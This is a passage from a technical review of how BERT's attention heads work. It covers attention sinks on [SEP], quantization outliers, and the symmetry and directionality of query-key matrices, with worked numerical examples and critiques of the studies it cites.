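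They draw a sharper contrast between the two rank-1 outputs than the algebra supports. In their view, the vertical line is a strong directional signal because all tokens attend to the same token, while the uniform pattern adds only background noise and leaves the residual connection to carry the information forward. But the output of a "closed" gate still depends on the words in the text. If "very", with the value vector (4, 2), replaces "not", the mean of the value vectors changes from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Later layers could use this output, much as simple text classifiers use averages of word vectors.

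Each token's own vector already reaches the next step through the residual connection. A diagonal head, the open gate, only adds a linear transformation of that vector.

Bonino and colleagues also state that a shifted diagonal lowers the rank of V, but in the example V and both shifted outputs have rank 2. A shift of one place gives an attention matrix with one uniform row and n − 1 rows containing a single 1. These n rows are linearly independent, so the shift leaves V's rank unchanged. Larger shifts produce several identical rows, but V has only 64 columns in BERT-base, so its rank is at most 64. In a text of 512 tokens, a shift of a few places leaves hundreds of distinct rows, normally more than enough to keep the rank at 64.

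### How well the gates describe real heads

Real attention rows usually fall between full attention on one token and uniform attention. If the attention weights from "good" to the four tokens are 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the gate model rounds them to full attention on "not" and predicts an output of (−4, 2). The actual output is (−2, 1.6), which is a little over half as long.

Bonino and colleagues allow for mixtures of patterns, which they say are the most common case. They argue that because AV is linear in A, an analyst can split A into pure patterns and consider each one separately. The row above is 0.6 times a single-point row plus 0.4 times a uniform row, and its output is indeed 0.6 × (−4, 2) + 0.4 × (1, 1) = (−2, 1.6).

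However, the split is not unique. The uniform matrix is also the average of four vertical lines, one on each token, so the same head can be described as either one closed gate or four directional gates. Bonino and colleagues note that a block can count as several short vertical lines. With four tokens, there are 4⁴ = 256 matrices with a single 1 in each row, while an attention matrix has only 12 free numbers, so most attention matrices can be split in many ways. A rule such as "use as few patterns as possible" might settle which split to use, but they don't propose one. The effect of one pattern on the final vectors also depends on what the other patterns and heads contribute, because the layer normalisation and feed-forward block after the head are nonlinear.

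The evidence for the gates is five example maps from layers 2, 4, 6 and 7 of one fine-tuned model, all for inputs the model classified correctly. Bonino and colleagues do not count how many heads fit each gate or measure how closely any head fits. The gate model is useful for calculating what an idealised pattern would do, but not for estimating how often BERT's heads do it.

### Entropy from layer to layer

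Bonino and colleagues also plot the Shannon entropy of the attention matrices by layer. They take low entropy to mean that a head has captured something, and high entropy to mean no pattern and little information. In their model, which classifies viral RNA, entropy is lower in the lower layers. They conclude that these layers find the relevant directions and that the upper layers mostly pass them on. They give no figures for how much entropy varies between heads or between inputs.

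The trend does not seem to hold for BERT in general. On Wikipedia text, Clark and colleagues found the broadest attention mainly in the lower layers, especially the first. The two models differ in data and training, and either could explain the disagreement.

Even where the trend holds, it is doubtful that lower entropy means a head has captured more information. In the four-token example, a head that attends only to [SEP] has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, but it passes on nothing because its output is (0, 0) for every token. A head with uniform attention has the maximum entropy, log 4 ≈ 1.39, and its output is (1, 1). This case matters because a large share of BERT's low-entropy attention goes to [SEP].

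### Half of the attention on a separator

Clark and colleagues found that [SEP] receives more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 of pre-trained BERT-base. Most of their texts have 128 tokens, two of which are [SEP], so an even spread would give [SEP] about 1.6%. Heads in the early layers attend heavily to [CLS], and those in the deepest layers to full stops and commas. Clark and colleagues suggest that the model may treat these tokens differently because [CLS] and [SEP] occur in every input and training never masks them, while full stops and commas are the most common tokens apart from "the".

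[SEP] gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP]. This makes it unlikely that other tokens attend to [SEP] to get a summary of its segment, because a token collecting such a summary should attend broadly to the segment. The explanation is still possible, since the remaining attention could add up over several layers.

Clark and colleagues propose that a head attends to [SEP] as a "no-op" (no operation) when its usual function doesn't apply. Head 8-10, which links direct objects to their verbs, is one example. To test the idea, they computed how strongly the loss on masked words depends on each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for these weights are very small, so slightly more or less attention to [SEP] hardly changes the model's predictions.

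Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found a likely reason. They wrote the contribution of a head to token i as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j),  with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

where α_ij is the attention weight and W_O is the head's part of the output projection. The contribution of token j therefore depends on both the weight and the length of f(x_j). They measured both in BERT-base, on 992 of the Wikipedia texts that Clark and colleagues had used. [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas receive high weights, but their contributions α_ij f(x_j) are generally small.

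Across all heads, the attention weight α and the length of f(x) tend to offset each other at these tokens. Their rank correlation is −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Because f includes the value bias, a short f([SEP]) means that the value computed from [SEP] nearly cancels the bias, so a head that attends only to [SEP] adds almost nothing.

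Part of this may reflect how BERT treats common words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that rarer words have longer f(x) vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length, or 0.69 without the special tokens and punctuation. Among about 30,000 vocabulary entries, [SEP] ranks 28th by frequency and [CLS] 50th. But frequency alone cannot explain the correlation of −0.69, which was measured for [SEP] alone across different heads and texts.

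The gradient result follows from the length result. If g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to y_i, the gradient with respect to α_ij is the dot product g_i · f(x_j), so a short f([SEP]) makes that second gradient small. The two results should therefore count as one piece of evidence that the content of [SEP] matters little.

Attention on [SEP] can still matter despite both results, because the weights in a row sum to 1, so more weight on [SEP] leaves less for other tokens. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to [SEP], whose value vector is zero, and 0.1 to "not", its output is a tenth of the value vector of "not". If we delete [SEP] from the row and rescale, the output becomes the full vector, ten times as long. A gradient with respect to one weight doesn't capture this effect if the other weights are held fixed.

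This also suggests a test for whether a vertical line is the useful signal that Bonino and colleagues describe. To help a classifier tell texts apart, the attended token's value vector must be long enough to matter and must change from text to text. A line on "not" may well meet both conditions, while one on [SEP] usually fails the first. Bonino and colleagues don't report the lengths of these vectors. In one of the studies they cite to show that vertical patterns are important, by Kovaleva and colleagues, the vertical stripes fell almost entirely on [CLS] and [SEP].

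### Extreme activations

Attention to [SEP] also causes a problem that engineers noticed when they tried to store transformers' internal numbers with less precision. Rounding each number to 8 bits leaves 256 possible levels. If a few numbers are far larger than the rest, the levels have to cover a wide range, and most of the ordinary numbers round to the same few values.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, traced these outliers in a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They defined outliers as values more than six standard deviations from the mean, and looked for them in the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in layers 10 and 11. The outliers occurred in only a few of the 768 dimensions, and more than 97% of them were at [SEP], full stops and commas. In one attention head they examined closely,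 nearly all the weight often went to these tokens, whose value vectors were close to zero. In other cases, the head gave other tokens some of the weight and so updated only some of the vectors.

*Quantizable Transformers* attributes the outliers to softmax, which never gives a weight of exactly zero. For one token out of 128 to receive 0.99 of a row's attention weight, its score has to exceed the others by log(99 × 127) ≈ 9.4. For 0.999, the gap is 11.8. Layer normalisation limits the size of the token vectors that produce these scores, so the preceding feed-forward block has to produce very large values in a few dimensions for them to stand out after normalisation. Since some weight always remains on the other tokens, the gradient never quite disappears, and training continues to enlarge the outliers.

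Bondarenko and colleagues tested this by pre-training BERT-base with two changes to attention, one at a time. The first, clipped softmax, multiplies each attention weight by 1.03, subtracts 0.03 and sets negative results to zero. The second gives each head a small learned gate that can reduce the head's output for any token without changing the attention weights. The table shows perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts masked words, before and after the model's numbers are rounded to 8 bits.

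| Type of attention | Perplexity | Largest activation | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| Clipped softmax | 4.41 | 20 | 4.55 |
| Learned switch | 4.45 | 39 | 4.65 |

With either change, the model did slightly better than the ordinary model at full precision. It did almost as well after rounding, which made the ordinary model useless. The outliers shrank when the researchers changed their supposed cause, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

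With 0.03 subtracted, clipped softmax turns every weight below 0.03/1.03 ≈ 0.029 into zero. In the 128-token sequences used for training, an even spread gives each token 0.0078, so a head can output exactly zero by attending to everything equally. When Bondarenko and colleagues subtracted 0.003 instead, the cut-off fell to about 0.003. An even spread was then above the cut-off and no longer gave zero output, and the largest activation was still 688.

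They saw similar behaviour in an image encoder, which has no separators or punctuation. Its outliers were at uninformative patches, often in the background, and these patches also received most of the attention in the head they examined. Clipped softmax was less successful in OPT, a text generator, where it raised perplexity from 15.84 to 16.29. The learned switch lowered it to 15.55.

### How the key-only term can produce a column

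The no-op explanation covers why heads attend to [SEP] but not how. The simplest candidate for the mechanism is the key-only term in the expanded attention score, because it adds the same amount to a token's score as a key, whatever the query.

Suppose a text has 128 tokens, including one [SEP]. The key-only term is 5 for [SEP] and 0 for the others, and all the remaining scores are 0. Since e⁵ ≈ 148, [SEP] receives 148/(148 + 127) ≈ 0.54 of the attention in every row, which forms a clear vertical line. Now suppose one token has a match that scores 8. Since e⁸ ≈ 2,981, the match receives 0.92 of the attention in that row and [SEP] receives 0.05. The key-only term therefore sets a default that a strong enough match overrides, as in head 8-10, where objects attend to verbs and other words attend to [SEP].

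*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) showed that a trained model uses this mechanism. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from most other tokens, whatever its relevance to them. In GPT-2, a text generator with learned position vectors and query biases, the sink is the first token. The researchers ran the model on 300 samples of English, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long, and measured the average attention weight on the first token from tokens in the second half of each sample.

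| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Remove the word vector of the first token | 0.561 |
| Set three selected columns of the key weights to zero | 0.367 |
| Set three random columns of the key weights to zero | 0.563 |

The sink depends on the position, not the word. The first feed-forward block turns the first position vector into one with very large values in three of its 768 dimensions. In most later layers, the query bias and key weights together have unusually large entries in the same three dimensions, so the key-only term is far larger at position 1 than elsewhere.

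The position of [SEP] changes with the length of the text, so BERT can't produce its column in quite the same way. That column has to come from the token's own vector. For [CLS], which is always first, either the position or the token's vector would work.

Removing the query biases from GPT-2 still leaves 0.251 of the attention on position 1, many times the even share of roughly 0.03. Ran-Milo and colleagues did not identify the remaining causes. One candidate is layer normalisation, which adds the same learned shift s to every token vector. If x_i = z_i + s, the query is

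x_iW_Q + b_Q = z_iW_Q + (sW_Q + b_Q)

so the shift acts as a second query bias. BERT has this shift as well. Setting b_Q to zero, as Namazifar and colleagues did in RoBERTa, therefore removes only part of what can make a column. They also measured only the final vectors and not the attention weights, so the size of the effect on BERT's vertical lines is still unknown.

### Encoders without biases

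Warner and colleagues removed the biases from ModernBERT's queries, keys and layer normalisation, so the model has neither b_Q nor s. *m3BERT* (2026), a multilingual encoder, also has no biases in its attention and feed-forward layers. Its designers left them out to save computation, citing evidence that biases contribute little to performance.

Vertical lines could still form in such models if all token vectors share a common component, which would act like a bias. Results from text generators suggest that such lines are likely. Ran-Milo and colleagues note that many generators without query biases have strong sinks, and that sinks also appear in models without position vectors or without feed-forward blocks. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that sinks receive about 60% of all attention in Mistral-7B, which has no query biases, and that their share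 is highest in the early layers.

In a generator, though, the first token is the only one that every later token can attend to, which makes it a natural choice for a sink. In BERT, every token can attend to every other, so such a restriction can't explain the columns at [SEP]. Most of ModernBERT's layers limit attention to a 128-token window, so in a long document, any sink in those layers would have to recur throughout the text, as punctuation does. Nobody seems to have published measurements of ModernBERT's attention to [CLS], [SEP] or punctuation, although the experiment would be easy.

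### Competing explanations of attention sinks

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of attention sinks, most of them on models other than BERT. It defines a sink as a token that receives a very large share of attention but carries little information of its own. Numerical definitions vary widely. One cited in the review counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives is more than 1,000 times the average. The weights in an n by n attention matrix sum to n, so a token receives 1 on average and at most n. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so it could never have a sink by this definition. *What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) instead requires that a certain share of the other tokens, from 30% to 50% depending on the setting, give the token a weight in the top tenth.

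Su and colleagues use the no-op explanation to account for why sinks arise at all, and the best evidence for it comes from changing softmax. One variant adds 1 to the denominator, which has the same effect as adding an invisible token with a score of zero and a value vector of zero. They report that this reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3% in a text generator. Another variant, whose weights need not sum to 1, eliminated sinks. It is still unclear how the value vectors at sinks become small during training. One proposal is that high attention and small values reinforce each other. If most tokens attend to [SEP] when they need no update, a large value vector there would disturb them all, and a smaller one makes [SEP] a better target for such tokens.

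A sink may also supply a constant bias. If the value at the sink is small but not zero, and roughly the same for every text, each token receives the same fixed vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this by giving GPT-2 an explicit learned key and value in every head. The extreme activations disappeared and performance did not change. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that a learned key is enough to draw the sink away from the first token, even if it adds nothing to the values. For a classifier, adding a constant differs little from adding nothing, since a constant can't distinguish one text from another.

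Ruscio and colleagues argue more ambitiously that sinks are reference points that let the model keep token vectors in a stable coordinate system. They find two such points in BERT and its multilingual relative XLM-RoBERTa, where attention shifts from the start token in early layers to the end token in deeper ones. This agrees with the earlier finding that attention moves from [CLS] to [SEP], but the no-op explanation fits that finding equally well. Su and colleagues note that the evidence for geometric accounts is mostly correlational and that these accounts don't explain why particular tokens become reference points. The small value vectors and the experiments with softmax favour the no-op explanation, at least for [SEP] in BERT.

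*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ablating the heads that attend most to the first token does little harm to text generators. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* found that removing the sink itself makes predictions worse, because the heads then add noise. The volume-control example above shows how both can be true. A head that puts most of its weight on the sink adds little to the output, so ablating it loses little. If the head stays but the sink is removed, that weight has to move to other tokens, whose values are not small.

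### Columns that may carry information

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) argues that sinks that look alike can perform different computations. Some suppress a head's output, while others provide a shared channel through which tokens exchange information. An attention map alone doesn't show which kind a sink is. The second kind is close to what Bonino and colleagues mean by a directional gate.

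In one case, extra sinks improved an encoder slightly. *CTR-Sink* (2025) describes a version of RoBERTa that predicts clicks from a text record of a user's past behaviour. Adding sink tokens to the record raised the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random click above a random non-click, from 0.7808 to between 0.7824 and 0.7836. The added tokens may have helped by carrying information or by absorbing unneeded attention, but the AUC alone doesn't show which.

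*JTCSE* (2025), however, treats attention to [SEP] and final punctuation in the deeper layers as a defect. It studies sentence embeddings, single vectors that represent whole sentences, taken from [CLS] without labelled training data. It argues that when attention goes to [SEP] instead of [CLS], the [CLS] vector captures less of the sentence's meaning.

Khovansky and Mukhanov also assume that attention to [CLS] reflects how much meaning a sentence has, and include it in their complexity score. Both arguments need to distinguish attention to [CLS] from attention by [CLS]. A high weight in the [CLS] column means that other tokens draw on the [CLS] vector, while the [CLS] row determines what [CLS] gathers from the sentence. Attention to [CLS] may still be a useful statistic, since removing it makes the complexity score less accurate, but it doesn't measure how much of the sentence reaches the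 vector that the classifier reads.

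## Are the query and key weights symmetric or directional?

Before a head adds the key-only term and divides by 8, the score for token i attending to token j is x_iMx_jᵀ, where M is the query-key matrix W_QW_Kᵀ. This is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in each of its two vectors. If M were the identity matrix, it would be the ordinary dot product.

Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part, M_s = (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, M_a = (M − Mᵀ)/2. Swapping the two tokens leaves x_iM_sx_jᵀ unchanged and reverses the sign of x_iM_ax_jᵀ. In the three-token example, where M has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), the score is 2 for "good" attending to "not" and 0 for the reverse. M_s contributes 1 to both scores, while M_a adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. A token's score with itself depends only on M_s, because M_a's contribution must equal its own negative and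 is therefore zero.

### Three meanings of "direction"

Papers about these weights use "direction" for three different properties. Bonino and colleagues use it for the vectors that a head stretches most. They call these vectors the head's direction cone and look for them through the singular values of W_Q and W_K. They don't say how close to the maximum the stretching has to be. Taken literally, their definition usually picks out a single line, and it would need a threshold, such as 90% of the maximum, to widen that line into a cone.

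*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) defines a directional matrix as one in which a few columns have much larger norms than the rest. Column k of M multiplies the k-th entry of the attended token's vector, so if that column has a large norm, the entry strongly affects how much attention the token receives. The columns of M therefore correspond to the 768 vector entries, not to tokens as in an attention matrix.

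Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, instead uses the antisymmetric part of M, written M_a, to define a directional asymmetry index, ‖M_a‖/‖M‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A head with an index of 0 is "reciprocal", and one with an index of 1 is purely directional.

Small matrices show that these properties can occur separately.

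| Rows of M | Most stretched direction | Columns longer than rows? | Asymmetry index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), (0, 1) | one, by a factor of 3 | no | 0 |
| (1, 0), (1, 0) | one, by a factor of 1.41 | yes, one column | 0.5 |
| (0, 1), (−1, 0) | none, all lengths stay the same | no | 1 |

Row k and column k have the same length in a symmetric or antisymmetric matrix, so a column can be longer than its matching row only in a mixture of the two. Column lengths also depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the 768 axes can spread the length of one long column over many, but it leaves the asymmetry index unchanged.

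The singular values of M can't show which of two tokens attends to the other, because Mᵀ has the same ones. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) proves that any measure based only on singular values gives the same result for an attention matrix and its transpose. A head that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the next could therefore have identical singular values.

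### Why a previous-token head needs an antisymmetric part

Suppose M is symmetric. Then the score between tokens i and i + 1, after the division by 8, is the same in both directions; call it c_i. Token i gives its predecessor exp(c_{i−1} − c_i) times as much weight as its successor. For this ratio to be at least 10 throughout a text, the score has to fall by at least log 10 ≈ 2.3 from each adjacent pair to the next, which adds up to at least 126 × 2.3 ≈ 290 over 128 tokens.

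The key-only term doesn't solve the problem. If it adds k_j to the score of token j, the logarithms of the ratios for tokens 2 to n − 1 sum to

c_1 − c_{n−1} + k_1 + k_2 − k_{n−1} − k_n

so the same fall of 290 has to come from one term or the other. A symmetric M can favour the previous token in a very short text, or very weakly in a long one. It can't do so in the same way at every position, because equal scores give a ratio of exactly 1. An antisymmetric part that adds 1.15 to the score of the predecessor and subtracts 1.15 from that of the successor gives a ratio of 10 everywhere.

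The antisymmetric part, M_a, need not be large compared with M for attention to be directional. Suppose the position vectors lie on the unit circle, 30 degrees apart, and M turns each one back by 30 degrees and multiplies it by 10. The score is then 10 for the previous token, 8.7 for the token itself and 5 for the next one. In a text of up to 12 tokens, every token after the first attends most to its predecessor, yet M_a accounts for only sin² 30° = 25% of the squared size of M. If the spacing and the rotation were both smaller, its share would be smaller too.

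Since BERT-base has several heads that attend mostly to the previous or the next token, we should expect its weights to be partly antisymmetric.

### How predicting words in both directions could make M symmetric

Saponati and colleagues start from the way training changes M. The derivative of the score x_iMx_jᵀ with respect to M is x_iᵀx_j, a 768 by 768 matrix of rank 1. The total change is a weighted sum of these matrices,

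ΔM ∝ Σ β_ij x_iᵀx_j

where i runs over the tokens the model has to predict and j over the tokens it can use as context. The number β_ij measures how much a higher score for the pair would improve the prediction.

A text generator predicts each token only from earlier ones, so each pair enters the sum once. If an encoder predicted every token from all the others, each pair would enter twice, with the roles reversed, and contribute

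β_ij x_iᵀx_j + β_ji x_jᵀx_i.

Since x_jᵀx_i is the transpose of x_iᵀx_j, this contribution is symmetric if β_ij = β_ji. The symmetry theorem of Saponati and colleagues relies on the approximation that β_ij and β_ji have the same sign and nearly the same size. They argue that predicting one token from another should be similar to predicting the reverse, which is plausible, but they don't derive it.

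A pair's contribution can be mostly symmetric even when β_ij and β_ji differ considerably. The most important condition is that they have the same sign. For example, if x_i = (1, 0), x_j = (0, 1), β_ij = 0.5 and β_ji = 0.3, the contribution has rows (0, 0.5) and (0.3, 0), and its symmetric part accounts for 0.32 of the 0.34 total squared size, or 94%. If β_ji is zero, meaning the pair is used in only one direction, the share falls to 50%. If β_ji is −0.5, the share is zero.

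The derivation also leaves out softmax. Including it preserves the sum of rank-1 matrices but changes the weights to

β_ij ∝ −A_ij g_i · (v_j − y_i)

where g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head output y_i, and v_j is the value vector of token j. For β_ij and β_ji to be similar, the attention weights A_ij and A_ji usually have to be similar too. For [SEP] they are not, because it receives far more attention from other tokens than it gives them.

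Another simplification concerns M itself, which training never adjusts directly. If G is the sum of rank-1 matrices above, a small step in W_Q and W_K changes M in proportion to

GW_KW_Kᵀ + W_QW_QᵀG.

Saponati and colleagues treat the change in W_QW_Kᵀ as proportional to G, but even a symmetric G can produce an asymmetric change if W_QW_Qᵀ and W_KW_Kᵀ differ.

### The effect of masking

BERT predicts only 15% of tokens, so most token pairs seem to count in one direction. For masking rates of 15% to 30%, Saponati and colleagues estimate about 25% as many two-way terms as one-way terms. At BERT's rate the ratio is 0.15/0.85 ≈ 18%, so two-way terms make up 15% of the total. In two-way pairs both tokens are masked, and in the first layer they usually carry no information about each other's words.

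This count is too pessimistic in that it includes only the attention rows of masked tokens. In every layer except the last, the rows of unmasked tokens also matter, because masked tokens can attend to those tokens in later layers. Over many texts, random masking also uses each pair of words equally often in both directions.

Still, the two directions involve different vectors, because a predicted token usually enters the first layer as a mask symbol, while its context enters as ordinary words. By the later layers, the network has partly filled in the missing word, so the two directions should be more alike. This might explain why Saponati and colleagues found that the later layers of their own encoders became more symmetric than the early ones, and did so faster.

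### Next-word training and long columns

In the theorem about text generators, a token's contribution to M depends on whether the token serves as context or is being predicted. When a token with vector x serves as context, it contributes uᵀx, where u is a weighted sum of the vectors of the tokens it helps predict. For example, if u = (3, 4) and x = (1, 0), the contribution has rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), so its columns have lengths 5 and 0, while its rows have lengths 3 and 4. When the model has to predict the token, the roles of rows and columns are reversed.

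In next-word training, the token at position k of n serves as context for n − k later tokens and is predicted from k − 1 earlier ones. Words that tend to come early therefore serve mostly as context. Saponati and colleagues conclude that long columns should become more common than long rows in the query-key weight matrix.

The printed proof doesn't establish column dominance. Every pair has one context token and one predicted token, so a surplus of context roles for some words requires a deficit for others. The squared column lengths and the squared row lengths also both sum to ‖M‖². The proof compares columns with rows for entries where the word vectors vary less than average, and the comparison reverses for entries where they vary more than average. The last step uses an inequality that implies the row lengths have the larger variance, but the conclusion requires the column lengths to vary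 more. The case for column dominance therefore rests on measurements of trained models.

### Measuring symmetry

Saponati and colleagues define a symmetry score as

s = 2(‖M_s‖² − ‖M_a‖²) / ‖M‖².

For the matrix M with rows (1, 3) and (1, 2), the symmetric part M_s has rows (1, 2) and (2, 2), and the antisymmetric part M_a has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The squared norms are 13 for M_s, 2 for M_a and 15 for M. The formula gives s = 2 × 11/15 ≈ 1.47, which is outside the paper's stated range of −1 to 1, where 1 is the score of a symmetric matrix. Without the factor of 2, the score is 0.73 and the stated range is correct. The error seems to come from the proof of the range, which relies on the trace of M² being at most half of ‖M‖². This bound fails for the identity matrix, for which the trace of M² equals ‖M‖².

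The published scores are all below 1, so the researchers could have computed either version. The conversions below assume the stated range. If the researchers used the printed formula, all the scores should be halved, which would not change the order of the models.

With the factor removed, the measures of symmetry are easy to convert into one another. The symmetric share of M is ‖M_s‖²/‖M‖² = (1 + s)/2, and Cirrincione's asymmetry index is √((1 − s)/2). A large matrix of independent random entries has a score s near 0, a symmetric share near 0.5 and an asymmetry index near 0.71. Because a head has an index of about 0.7 before any training, that value alone doesn't show that the head has learned to be directional.

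The directionality score is the difference between two totals (rows minus columns) divided by their sum. The column total adds up the lengths of all columns that are longer than the average column by a set number of standard deviations, and the row total does the same for rows. A score of −1 means that only columns stand out, and a score of 1 means that only rows do.

### Scores of trained models

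The table shows the median scores that Saponati and colleagues report across each model's layers, along with the symmetric share and asymmetry index calculated from those scores.

| Model | Type | Symmetry score | Symmetric share | Asymmetry index | Directionality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | encoder | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.34 | −0.79 |
| ALBERT-base | encoder | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.37 | −0.07 |
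| BERT-base | encoder | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.49 | −0.08 |
| BERT-large | encoder | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.53 | −0.03 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.64 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | generator | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA2-7B | generator | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.66 | −0.26 |
| Mistral-7B | generator | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 | −0.58 |

The older encoders are clearly more symmetric than the generators, but ModernBERT's score is close to GPT-2's and slightly below the 0.19 of DistilGPT2, a compressed GPT-2. If the number of two-way pairs determined symmetry, ModernBERT should be more symmetric than BERT, because it masks 30% of the tokens instead of 15%. Its rotary positions may partly explain its low score, because with them M describes only pairs at distance zero. Results about BERT's symmetry therefore may not apply to newer encoders.

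Column dominance separates the two types less well. BERT-tiny, a two-layer encoder, has the most negative score in the table, while the first GPT model's score is only −0.18. The score depends on the few rows and columns that pass the threshold, so it may be unstable in small matrices.

Published models differ in more than their training task, so the models Saponati and colleagues trained themselves are better evidence. They trained the same 12-layer BERT design once to recover masked words and once to predict the next word, for 200,000 steps on each of three text collections. On all three, the masked-word version became more symmetric and the next-word version more column-dominant, though the gap in column dominance was sometimes small. In T5-type models, which have both an encoder and a decoder, the encoder was also more symmetric, but the two parts did not differ significantly in column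 dominance.

These scores describe the sum of the query-key matrices of all heads in a layer. No head uses this sum to compute attention, and the antisymmetric parts of different heads can cancel in it, so a layer can score as symmetric even when its heads are not. For example, if one head rotates position vectors back by 30 degrees and another rotates them forward by 30 degrees, each matrix has an antisymmetric part, but their sum is a multiple of the identity and gets a perfect symmetry score of 1. Such cancellation could affect the score of BERT-base's second layer, which contains both a previous-token head and a next-token head.

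### Single heads against a random baseline

O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, measured the symmetric share of each of 9,512 heads from fourteen models and compared it with the share expected from random query and key weights. This baseline is 1/2 + 1/(2N) for token vectors with N entries, or 0.5007 when N is 768. In each model, between 76% and 99% of the heads were above the baseline, compared with roughly half if the weights were random.

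All fourteen models are text generators, from the GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and Mistral families, so the result can't confirm that training in both directions makes encoders symmetric. It shows that some symmetry also develops without such training, but O'Desky doesn't explain why. Exceeding the baseline also doesn't require much symmetry, since a share of 0.51 is enough. GPT-2's layers exceed it with a share of about 0.58 but are far less symmetric than BERT-base's.

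O'Desky also proves a fact about M_s that applies to encoders. If q and k are the query and key of the same token, without biases, the token's score with itself is

q · k = (‖q + k‖² − ‖q − k‖²)/4.

In BERT, a vector's score with itself is a sum of 64 squares minus another sum of 64 squares. Unless the query and key weights are linearly dependent, M_s therefore has 64 positive, 64 negative and 640 zero eigenvalues. A vector along one of the corresponding axes has a score with itself of the same sign as that axis's eigenvalue. The toy head has one positive eigenvalue, 1, and one negative eigenvalue, −1.

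The equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues follow from the design of the head, but training determines their sizes. In O'Desky's sample, the positive eigenvalues outweighed the negative ones in 57% of the heads, the reverse was true in 14%, and the rest were nearly balanced. A symmetric head can therefore give similar tokens more or less attention, and the symmetry score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

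### Starting training from a symmetric M

If training makes M more symmetric, starting with a symmetric M might save time. Saponati and colleagues tested this on 4-layer and 12-layer encoders by setting W_K equal to W_Q at the start and then letting both change freely. They compared these models' final loss on masked words with that of models that started from independent random weights.

| Layers | Training text | Final loss, random start | Final loss, symmetric start | Speed-up |
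|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Jigsaw (online comments) | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 | Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 | Red Pajama (web text) | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 | Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 | Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 | Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

A speed-up of 73% means that the symmetric model reached the other model's final loss with 27% of the training. The gains were much smaller with 12 layers, the size of BERT-base, and on Jigsaw the larger model ended up slightly worse. The table gives one loss per condition and no variation between runs, so differences as small as 0.256 against 0.247 are hard to judge. It also doesn't show whether the models became better at classification.

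The symmetric models lost some of their symmetry during training, though they stayed more symmetric than the others. Complete symmetry apparently does not suit the task, which is consistent with the argument about previous-token heads.

Setting W_K equal to W_Q makes M symmetric, but it also makes q equal k for every token, so M has no negative eigenvalues and no token can have a negative score with itself. It also gives M a strong diagonal, because each diagonal entry of W_QW_Qᵀ is a sum of 64 squares and is about eight times as large as a typical entry elsewhere. The model therefore begins with heads in which similar tokens attend to each other, and this may be what speeds up training. To test whether the symmetry or the preference for similar tokens is responsible, one could start from W_QDW_Qᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix with equal numbers of 1s and −1s. This matrix is also symmetric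 but doesn't favour similar tokens.

### The diagonal of M

Some evidence suggests that the query-key matrices in trained BERT models also have a strong diagonal. In *What Can a Single Attention Layer Learn?*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2023) plotted these matrices from layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 of BERT-base and found them closer to the identity than to a random matrix with mean zero. If M is close to a multiple of the identity, the score is close to a multiple of the dot product of the two token vectors, and repeated or related words attend to each other, as they do in some BERT heads.

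The plots show only the top left 32 by 32 block of each matrix, less than 0.2% of its entries. They also show absolute values, so a strongly negative diagonal, which would reduce attention between similar tokens, would look the same as a strongly positive one. The M of a single head has a rank of at most 64, so it can resemble the identity on at most 64 of 768 independent directions.

Fu and colleagues used the observation to motivate a theoretical model with a single attention layer, fixed random query-key matrices, trainable values and a simpler function in place of softmax. They proved that adding the identity to each random matrix greatly reduces the number of examples needed to learn certain functions of token similarity. In simulations with 16-dimensional vectors, the version with the identity did better when the target depended on the query's similarity to each key, and worse when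 the target depended on the keys alone. A strong diagonal seems to help with only some tasks, which might be one reason the symmetric start didn't help everywhere.

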